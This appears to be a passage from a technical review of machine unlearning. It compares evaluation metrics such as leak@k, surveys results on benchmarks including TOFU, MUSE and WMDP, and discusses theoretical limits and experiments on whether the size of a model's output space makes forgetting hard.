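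Another model can judge the meaning of an answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues use one trained to decide whether one text entails another, meaning that a reader of the first would normally conclude that the second is true. They also ask GPT-4o-mini for a "yes" or "no" on whether a reply conveys the essential information. Either judge could accept "He repaired cars for a living" and reject an answer that says he was a baker. Qiu and colleagues warn that such judges are hard to inspect and may have biases of their own. A judge also can't tell from a correct reply whether the tested model remembered the fact or guessed it.

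### Testing the tests

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 such scores detect knowledge. They trained 30 small Llama models on material containing the facts about 20 TOFU authors, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A good score should be higher for any model trained on the facts than for any model trained without them. ROUGE ranked a pair of models correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extraction strength was the most reliable score overall, and the truth ratio came third.

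The overall ranking also depends on how the scores behave when someone alters an unlearned model. Dorna and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, which should not restore anything the model has really lost. Separately, they trained the models briefly on the forget set again. Many models that looked successful on ROUGE relearned the facts faster than a retrained model learned them, so the low overlap had probably hidden knowledge that was still in the weights.

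*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 scores. Extraction strength ranked pairs correctly 89% of the time, but a score based on the model's internal activations did better. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since applied the same kind of check to models that handle images and text.

None of the 60 models used to measure the score's accuracy had been through unlearning. A method that lowers the probability of one recorded sentence may produce a model unlike those in either group, so a score that separates the groups well could still fail on that model.

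### The worst of many answers

Most tests have the model write one answer by greedy decoding. Chatbots usually sample their answers, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed a measure called leak@k for this situation. If $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th sampled answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full leak, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

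This is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. The scores can come from ROUGE, an entailment model or another judge.

When every answer either leaks or doesn't, and each leaks with probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that leaks in 1% of its answers would pass a test of one sampled answer 99 times out of 100. Over 128 answers, the chance of at least one leak is about 72%.

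The tester doesn't know $p$, so the researchers sample $n = 200$ answers and count the number $c$ that leak. They then work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers would contain a leak:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For $k = 128$, one leak in 200 gives an estimate of 64%, and two leaks give 87%. A single estimate can therefore be far off, but the method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct. Putting $c/n$ into the earlier formula would give too low a result on average, because the curve flattens as $p$ rises.

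Scores such as ROUGE can take any value from 0 to 1. For these, the researchers sort the 200 scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}$ to $s_{(n)}$, set $s_{(0)} = 0$, and compute

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(s_{(j)} - s_{(j-1)}\right)\left(1 - \binom{j-1}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)$$

The second bracket is the chance that the best of $k$ answers drawn from the 200 has a score of at least $s_{(j)}$. The maximum score of just $k$ answers would also be an unbiased estimate, but it would vary more between runs. On TOFU, writing 200 answers to each of 400 questions took only 10 minutes, and scoring them took 30.

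#### Results on the invented authors

The table gives the leak@k results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 authors. An entailment model judged the answers.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
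| NPO+ENT | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. NPO+ENT adds a penalty that makes the model's predictions less varied, and BLUR-NPO changes how training balances forgetting and retaining. LoUK is the method from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*. PMC trains the model on its own preferred answers.

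The retrained model "leaks" on 62% of the questions when it is sampled 128 times per question, so an unlearned model should be compared with that figure, not zero. NPO's rate is 12 percentage points higher and GradDiff's is 21 points higher. LoUK looks much too suppressed when sampled once, at 4.9% against the retrained model's 16.9%, but the two are almost level after 128 samples. PMC stays far below the retrained model and does worse than the other methods on the authors it should remember. The RULE procedure described earlier has an even lower leak rate than PMC.

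Leaks are spread very unevenly across questions. With NPO, an average of 20.6% of answers leak. If every question leaked at that rate, eight answers to each would expose 84% of the facts. The measured figure is 47.6%, so some questions must leak often and others almost never.

Similar averages can hide differences on individual questions. The NPO model leaked on 19% of questions under greedy decoding and, at a similar rate, in 20.5% of sampled answers on average. But sampled answers leaked 10.7% of the time on questions that had seemed safe under greedy decoding, and only 62.4% of the time on questions that had leaked.

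Greedy decoding also understated leakage from the retrained model, which leaked on 8.3% of questions under greedy decoding and in 16.8% of sampled answers. NPO looks more than twice as leaky as the retrained model under greedy decoding, but the two look fairly similar under sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. Their results support this for GradDiff, but the evidence on TOFU is weaker for BLUR-NPO and LoUK, since neither leaks more than the retrained model.

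The entailment judge is also strict. It counted only 28.8% of the model's sampled answers as leaks before unlearning, even though the model had trained on these answers. Replies that reveal part of a long answer probably often score zero.

#### The settings for sampling

Two settings control how varied sampled answers are. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low value favours the most likely tokens. Top-p restricts each choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The table uses 1 for both, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose as more answers were sampled, even at a high temperature.

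A company that runs a chatbot could therefore reduce leaks by restricting it to the most likely tokens. But that only hides the unlikely answers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the restriction.

### The bus to Hel

On the MUSE news articles, most unlearning methods scored almost as high as the model before unlearning when sampled repeatedly. Leak@k, measured here by ROUGE against short keyword answers, rose from 0.38 with one answer to 0.97 with 128 for the model before unlearning, and from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO. With 128 answers, GradDiff reached 0.93, SimNPO 0.95 and BLUR-NPO 0.79.

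One of the questions is which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model produced a string of meaningless codes, and the output of three unlearned models was equally useless. When the researchers sampled 64 answers from each model and picked the most revealing one, every model produced 669, including the retrained model.

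The retrained model may have guessed 669. A replacement for 666 is likely to be a nearby number, and once a reply has begun with "66", only the last digit is left to guess. If a model wrote 669 in 1% of its replies, it would have a 47% chance of writing it at least once in 64 replies. The sampling used a temperature of 0.2, which makes unlikely tokens much rarer, so 669 was probably one of the model's more likely guesses.

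In other examples, the retrained model correctly stated that hackers had stolen more than 100 gigabytes of data and that Vodafone planned to cut 11,000 jobs. The first figure is easy to guess, but the second is harder, and the model may have learned it from another text.

A correct answer among 64 replies is weak evidence that unlearning failed. The tester needs to sample the retrained model equally often on the same questions and compare the results. Questions with few plausible answers are especially poor tests, because any model will eventually get them right.

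The measure also uses the true answer to pick out the most revealing reply. Someone who sees the 64 replies without knowing the bus number can't tell that 669 is right, unless it comes up much more often than the others. For private facts, how often the true answer appears may therefore matter more than whether it appears at all. The most revealing reply matters more for copyright, since reproducing the lyrics even once is copying, and for dangerous instructions that an attacker can try out.

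### When likelihood and generation disagree

A model can stop writing an answer and still assign it a high probability. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, examined this using OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They made it forget facts such as capital cities and who wrote particular books, and compared facts that are common in the training data with rarer ones. As an example of a common fact, "China" and "Beijing" occur close together about 28 million times.

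The researchers tested each fact in two ways. First, they asked the model a reworded question and let it answer freely. Then they gave it the question with the correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For common facts, the free answers sometimes got much worse, but the probability of "True" stayed above 99%. For rarer facts, results declined on both tests.

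The second test presents only correct answers for the forgotten facts, so a model that had simply become inclined to reply "True" would get the same score. The decline for rarer facts makes that inclination less likely to be the whole explanation.

The tests also gave conflicting results about damage to other knowledge. As unlearning went on, the model got worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, but its scores on two tests based on the probabilities it assigned to given answers did not fall. A developer who relied only on such probabilities could therefore miss both successful suppression and serious damage.

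Krishnan and colleagues report that the disagreement grows with model size. They trained four models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. They then applied gradient ascent to questions about some of the others, and tested whether the models could still complete sentences from those people's biographies.

In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20%. The model could still complete many of the biographies, and did about 20 percentage points better on people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training. Larger models lost more of their ability to answer the questions but retained more of the biographies.

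Both of these tests score text that the model writes, so the comparison across sizes is between two ways of questioning the model. It supports the broader point that forgetting in one format may not carry over to another, and that this problem worsens with model size, at least among very small models. Only the experiment on OLMo-7B directly compares likelihood with free answers, and it used a single model size.

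### Multiple choice

The WMDP benchmark avoids the problems of free text by treating the model as a classifier with four labels. According to *TULIP* (2026), the benchmark has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

The 25% target makes the results look more precise than they are. If a model retains a share $s$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)/4$. Under that assumption, the 31.9% that Zhong, Yang and Zhu measured on the biology questions after RMU would mean that the model retains the answers to about 9% of the questions, or nearly 120. An accuracy of 25% also doesn't prove that the model has lost the answers, because unlearning may have disrupted only the link between the right answer and its letter.

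Reisizadeh and colleagues found signs of such disruption after NPO. They added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and scored the text of each option instead of its letter. The NPO model chose the new option 94% of the time, the RMU model 63% and the original model 12%. The earlier experiment with shuffled options showed that a model may favor "I don't know" for reasons other than ignorance.

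Repeated sampling is especially misleading on four-option multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random has a 90% chance of picking the right answer at least once in eight tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that RMU's leak@k accuracy rises with the number of samples, but it would also rise if the model had forgotten everything. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% however many answers they drew, which suggests that the model kept choosing the same letter.

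The test without answer options is more informative. The RMU model wrote relevant content when sampling was unrestricted, and almost none when temperature and top-p were both 0.2. The NPO model leaked nothing because it wrote gibberish or replaced key words with asterisks. In one case, the RMU model picked a wrong option, which counts as successful forgetting, but then described the right one in its free answer.

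## Is the size of the output space the real cause?

A multiple-choice test restricts a language model to a few answers only during testing. An experiment can also restrict it to those answers during unlearning. If the size of the output space is the main obstacle, unlearning should then become about as easy as it is in a small classifier.

### A language model with two answers

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, ran this experiment with Llama 2 7B on 21 tasks. The tasks included science questions, physical common sense, reading comprehension and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Each question had two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

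For each task, the researchers trained the model on up to 1,000 questions with the correct answers. They then trained it on the same questions again, picking one of the two answers at random on every pass. To see whether the forgetting spread beyond these questions, they tested the model on new ones and computed a forget ratio:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy after forgetting}}{\text{accuracy after training} - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

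A ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy has fallen to chance, and 0 means it has not fallen. If chance is 50% and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the ratio is 0.25.

The model learned to give near-random answers to the questions used for forgetting. On new questions, the results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows accuracy after forgetting for some of these tasks, with 100 and with 1,000 training questions.

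| Task | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 84% | 86% |
| Hard science questions (ARC Challenge) | 66% | 50% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 71% | 69% |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 77% | 50% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 59% | 50% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 57% | 50% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 61% | 79% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that common-sense knowledge tends to be harder to forget than entailment and grammar tasks, though there are clear exceptions, such as MultiNLI. They also conclude that the number of questions matters little, but of the 19 tasks they list, accuracy fell to 50% on eight with 1,000 questions and on none with 100. Some of the 50% figures may overstate how well the method works, because training stopped as soon as test accuracy dropped below that level.

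The model forgot the hard science questions more readily than the easy ones, so difficulty did not explain the pattern. Forgetting spread somewhat better when the model had been less confident in the right answers, and when its internal representations of the questions varied less. The choice of training questions mattered surprisingly little. For example, a model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but began to guess on entailment questions.

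Even where the model's accuracy had fallen to chance, it still contained the knowledge. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal representations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe worked about as well after unlearning as before.

The experiment removed two of the difficulties of free text, because the target was clear and the developer had a wrong answer ready for every question. Forgetting was still unreliable, but the experiment didn't reduce the vocabulary itself. The model's output layer covered 32,000 tokens, and the researchers compared the two answers by their average token probability.

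It is also stricter than the retrained standard. A model never trained on the 1,000 questions would keep whatever ability it had before, and Llama 2 could already do many of these tasks. High accuracy on new questions therefore doesn't always mean that unlearning failed. On some tasks, though, accuracy stayed above this earlier level, so the model had kept part of what the extra training taught it.

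The pattern across tasks was broadly the same in two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2. All three are far weaker than current models, which may behave differently.

### Two labels and an impossible request

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that unlearning can be impossible even for a classifier with only two labels. Their proof covers methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO work this way when the developer doesn't add a retain loss.

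Suppose a classifier labels a number "positive" if it reaches some threshold, and training puts the threshold at the smallest positive example. Training on positive examples at 3, 4 and 9 produces a threshold of 3, and so does training on positive examples at 3, 8 and 9. If the example at 3 is then deleted, retraining would move the threshold to 4 in the first case and to 8 in the second. But the unlearning method receives the same threshold and the same deleted example in both cases, so it must treat them identically, and no single threshold is close to both 4 and 8.

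Choosing a result at random doesn't solve the problem. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much the method's distribution of results may differ from that of retraining, where zero means the two are indistinguishable. Radić and colleagues also require the method to leave a model roughly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without this rule, a method could pass by returning the same useless model every time. Let $u$ be the probability that the method breaks this rule.

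If $N$ training sets lead to the same trained model but to $N$ well-separated retrained models, the method has to put some probability near each of the $N$. Those probabilities can't add up to more than one, which leads to

$$\varepsilon \ge \log N + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the exact measure of distance. A companion bound gets stricter as the method becomes more precise:

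$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{N-1}{N} - \log u$$

With two training sets, $\gamma = 1/2$ and $u = 1\%$, this bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 3.2.

The result is worse for a hard-margin support-vector classifier, which separates two labels with the widest possible gap. Deleting one example and retraining can move the weights arbitrarily far, so no finite $\varepsilon$ works for every training set. Part of that distance comes from the scale of the weights, but their direction can also change by a right angle.

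The difficulty comes from information that training discards. In the threshold example, the model keeps only the smallest positive example, so if that example is deleted, the model no longer has the next one, which it needs to set the new threshold. For training sets of $n$ points drawn from $N$ positions, Radić and colleagues construct cases in which the ordinary threshold carries $\log_2(N/n)$ bits about the data. To support deletions of up to $m$ points, the model must store about $m$ times as many bits. If $N/n$ is 1,024 and $m$ is 100, that is about 1,000 bits instead of 10.

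This argument does not depend on the number of labels. It supports Yao and colleagues' point about inaccessible training data more than their point about outputs. An image researcher can usually give the unlearning method the whole retain set, but a language model developer may have only a small sample of it.

The proof covers the worst case and doesn't rule out every method of this kind. A model that stored its entire training set could handle any deletion, and large networks memorise a lot of their training data. Whether an unlearning method could use that memorised data is an open question.

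### Entangled and memorised pictures

Difficulty also varies widely among image classifiers that share the same list of labels. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, removed different groups of 3,000 pictures from the same training data. They scored each method by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained model's:

$$(1-d_f)(1-d_r)(1-d_t)$$

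Here $d_f$, $d_r$ and $d_t$ are the differences between the two models' accuracies on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

One set of experiments varied entanglement, the degree to which the forget set and retain set overlap in the network's internal representations. The measure divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between their averages, so it is high when the sets are hard to separate. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

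| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Random relabelling | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Every method did worse as entanglement increased, and random relabelling declined most. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because, when a picture in the forget set and one in the retain set have nearly the same representation, training the network to label one a frog makes it label the other a frog too.

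Their other factor is memorisation. The memorisation score of a picture is the probability that a model trained on it labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero, while a mislabelled or very unusual picture can score close to one. Most unlearning methods did worse on highly memorised pictures, for which the original and retrained models differ most. For the least memorised pictures, the original model already matched the retrained one well.

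Some of the decline in the table may come from memorisation rather than entanglement. In the entanglement experiment on CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score was 0.08 in the low-entanglement group and 0.39 in the high-entanglement group.

Splitting the forget set by memorisation level and treating each part separately helped. On CIFAR-10, further training on the retain set scored 0.85 when applied to the whole forget set at once and 0.94 when applied to three parts in turn. The best result, 0.97, came from leaving the least memorised pictures alone and using a different method for each of the other two parts.

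#### From ten labels to a hundred

The same study used mixed forget sets of the same size on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which allows a rough check of whether the number of labels matters.

| Method | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a penalty that shrinks weights | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training | 0.80 | 0.86 |
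| Random relabelling of the most relevant weights | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Two methods did worse with more labels and two did better. This is weak evidence, since the pictures and the network changed along with the labels, and 100 labels is far fewer than a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A cleaner experiment would train the same network design on the same pictures and change only the set of labels. CIFAR-100 would suit this because every picture has both a narrow label and one of 20 broad ones.

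#### Memorised texts and common facts

Memorisation also varies from one text to another in a language model. Zhao and colleagues mention parallel work by Barbulescu and Triantafillou, who apply unlearning only to the most memorised texts in the forget set. The two groups define memorisation differently, so their scores can't be compared directly.

How often a fact appears in the training data also matters. Krishnan and colleagues found that OLMo-7B forgot rare facts more thoroughly than common ones. The vocabulary was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. A common fact is entangled with more of the retain set, and a retrained model might still know it.

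### Does a larger model forget less easily?

Larger models take more compute to unlearn, but their size could also make the forgetting itself harder. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, which introduced MASC, tests this on Qwen2.5, a family of models that share a vocabulary. The researchers trained models of different sizes on TOFU and then made each one forget a tenth of the dataset's authors.

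Before unlearning, larger models had memorised more. The overlap between a model's answers and the recorded ones grew roughly as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.27 for the original questions and 0.11 for reworded ones. A model ten times as large would have about 1.9 times the overlap on the original questions and 1.3 times on the reworded ones. This growth can't continue for long, because the overlap can't exceed one and the seven-billion-parameter model was already close to that.

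After unlearning with either MASC or SimNPO, the difference in memorisation largely disappeared, and overlap on the forgotten authors was similar at every model size. The larger models kept more of their other knowledge, so greater size improved the overall result in this test. However, the measures only cover word overlap in answers to questions, and Krishnan and colleagues found that forgetting in one format carried over less well to another as the size of their very small models increased.

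### The order of training

Language models usually learn in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages affects how unlearning proceeds. Their results apply to methods that use only gradients from the forget set, not to methods that also use retained data.

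Their proof uses linear regression, where the model predicts a number and has no vocabulary at all. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. If $\Delta_0$ is that difference, then after $t$ steps of gradient ascent it has become

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X$$

where $X$ contains the $k$ examples in the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the forget set is a single example of length one and $\eta$ is 0.05. The part of the difference that lies along this example then grows by 10% at every step, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. The two models' predictions therefore move apart, and eventually they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

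The researchers then tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model further in four stages: following instructions, answering questions about the TOFU authors, doing mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and the researchers put that stage first, second, third or last. They kept the other three stages in the same order, so removing the refusals would leave the same training sequence in all four cases.

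Unlearning was usually slowest when refusal training came last. After one pass of gradient ascent on Llama 8B, the average log-probability of a refusal had fallen by 14.9 when refusal training came first and by 2.9 when it came last. Training on refusals last gave the smallest drop in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The order also affected the side effects of unlearning. On the two largest models, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

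#### Two wordings of the same answer

In one experiment on paraphrases, Yu and colleagues wrote 40 unsafe requests, each with one refusal and two harmful answers that said the same thing in different words. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the three kinds of answer in all six possible orders. In each case, they used gradient ascent to suppress one harmful wording and observed the effect on the other.

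In four of the six training orders, only the suppressed wording became less likely. In the other two, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. The difference appeared after five passes through the data and was clear after ten. The vocabulary, texts, unlearning method and model size were the same every time, so whether the paraphrase also became less likely depended on the training order.

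This small experiment used one model and a method that tends to break models if it runs for long. Still, it weakens the idea that squeezing alone determines what happens to a paraphrase. Training history seems to affect how strongly the weights shared by the two wordings counteract squeezing.

### The same methods on pictures and text

Another approach is to apply the same unlearning methods to several kinds of data, as *MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) does for images, text, speech and video. It uses nine datasets and deletes between 1% and 10% of the training examples. To adapt random relabelling to generated text, Cheng and Amiri suggest giving each deleted example the answer from a retained example.

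A small output space evidently doesn't guarantee easy unlearning. Existing methods had difficulty with speech and video classifiers, although both choose from short lists of labels. The video dataset, for example, has 101 actions.

Cheng and Amiri reject the model retrained without the deleted examples as a standard, and count low performance on those examples as success. That target is too strict for randomly deleted examples if the retrained model is the standard, which may partly explain why some tasks look hard. The datasets also differ greatly in size, from 183 biographies to 85,000 recordings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the outputs.

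*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* keeps the unlearning methods fixed and varies how well the model has learned. Grokking is a jump in performance on new data that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. The study applies the methods to image classifiers from before and after this jump, to make them forget some of the pictures in two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and compares the results.

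Before the jump, the gradients of the forget set and the retain set pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 in one network, so any step that raised the loss on one set would raise it on the other. After the jump, the similarity was 0.43, and unlearning did less damage. With a method called SCRUB, accuracy on new pictures was 82% after the jump and 73% before it, though much of this gap existed before unlearning. Accuracy on the forget set was 79% after the jump and 85% before it. The later model thus treated forgotten pictures much like new ones, as a retrained model would be expected to.

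The language experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model, on TOFU. The model as a whole never showed such a jump, so the researchers compared individual questions. They called a question "grokked" if its loss hardly fell after the first 20 of 100 passes, and "ungrokked" if its loss kept falling substantially. When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove 50 questions, extraction strength fell from 0.60 to 0.34 for grokked questions, but only to 0.52 for ungrokked ones. The score for the retained questions was also higher in the grokked case, at 0.61 compared with 0.56.

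Similar causes may therefore be at work in pictures and text, but "grokked" means different things in the two cases. In the language experiment, it mostly means that the model learned the question early, perhaps because the answer was easy. Zhang and colleagues found a modest tendency in the opposite direction, with the examples learned first being forgotten last. They used random answers and a different measure of forgetting, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

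### The same vocabulary without left-to-right writing

Some of the difficulty could come from writing left to right. Masked diffusion language models make it possible to check this, because they write in no fixed order but still make each prediction with a softmax over the whole vocabulary. They start with an answer made up entirely of blanks, predict all the blanks at once, fill some in, and repeat. They can use words on both sides of a blank.

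*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proposed MDU, the first unlearning method for these models. MDU hides the question from a copy of the original model and records the copy's predictions for the blanks in the answer. It then trains the model to make similar predictions when given the question. If the question about the mechanic no longer affects the answer, the model should rely on general expectations about fathers' jobs. A setting $\tau$ controls the target, which ranges from a flat distribution over the vocabulary at 0 to the copy's own prediction at 1.

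Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, tested MDU again, along with methods designed for ordinary language models. They could not reproduce the original figures, partly because the published code was incomplete. For the model Dream, with $\tau = 1$, Lee and colleagues had reported an overlap of 0.90 with the true answers about retained authors, but Garber and Tirer measured 0.39. The table gives their results for another model, LLaDA, where the task was to forget a tenth of TOFU's authors.

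| Method | Overlap on forgotten authors | Overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MDU | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| EMDU | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The familiar problems, including leaks, all appear here. Gradient ascent damaged the model's knowledge of both groups of authors equally, DPO hardly forgot, and NPO forgot more but did considerable damage. When asked where the invented author Ji-Yeon Park was born, a model treated with MDU at $\tau = 0$ produced broken text that still contained "Seoul, South Korea". At $\tau = 1$, it answered fluently that she was born in Seoul, and it answered another question with a confident but wrong name.

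Diffusion models don't write in a fixed order, which also creates a new version of the gap between scoring and writing. A model may produce a fact when it fills in a pattern of blanks that the unlearning loss never covered. Garber and Tirer cite other work showing that the success of unlearning in these models depends heavily on the length of the answer and the number of steps used to fill it in.

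#### Why MDU stalls

Garber and Tirer trace part of MDU's weakness to its loss. When the model gives a memorised word a probability near one, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, so training barely lowers the probabilities that most need to fall. Before unlearning, the model gave the memorised word a probability above 99% at 77% of the positions they examined in the answers to be forgotten. After nine passes with this loss, it still did so at 19% of them. Reversing the two distributions in the loss, which makes the gradient on each logit the model's probability minus the target's, reduced that share to 0.9%.

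Their own method, EMDU, uses the reversed loss and also hides the whole answer from the copy, since a few visible words can reveal the rest. With EMDU, LLaDA returned an empty answer to 72% of the questions about forgotten authors, and Dream to 99%. The overlap on these questions is far below what retrained models usually reach on TOFU, so the method suppresses answers more than it reproduces the effect of retraining.

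Left-to-right writing therefore isn't necessary for the difficulty to arise. These experiments can't show how much the size of the vocabulary contributes, because they didn't change it.

### What the outputs still explain

People who blame the outputs can accept most of this evidence. Entanglement explains why forgetting cats might damage a classifier's knowledge of dogs, but not why people would disagree about what a model should output instead. Zhao and colleagues had three accuracies as a clear target in every experiment. An image classifier has only one way to output "cat", however much it memorises and whether or not it is trained in stages.

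The experiment with two wordings fits this reply well. The order of training determined whether the second wording survived, but there was a second wording only because the model answered in language. The two-answer tasks also fit the reply. They show that unlearning can fail even when the target is clear, but an unclear target could still cause problems when the model can answer freely.

However, this defence no longer supports the claim that the size of the output space is the cause. Two wordings were enough to produce the problem, and the number of tokens in a vocabulary doesn't measure how many outputs share a meaning.

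Having only a few possible answers also doesn't prevent unlearning from damaging the rest of a model's knowledge. In the experiment by Shkabrii and colleagues with eight occupations and eight university subjects, RMU removed the model's knowledge of the occupations, but also most of what it knew about the subjects.

A direct test would train two copies of one language model on the same facts about invented people. One copy would learn to pick each person's job from a fixed list of eight, and the other would learn to state it in free sentences. If the people to forget, the order of training and the retain set were the same for both, any difference in how hard the people were to unlearn would come from the form of the answers. Lengthening the list from eight jobs to several thousand would then show whether the size of the output space has a separate effect.
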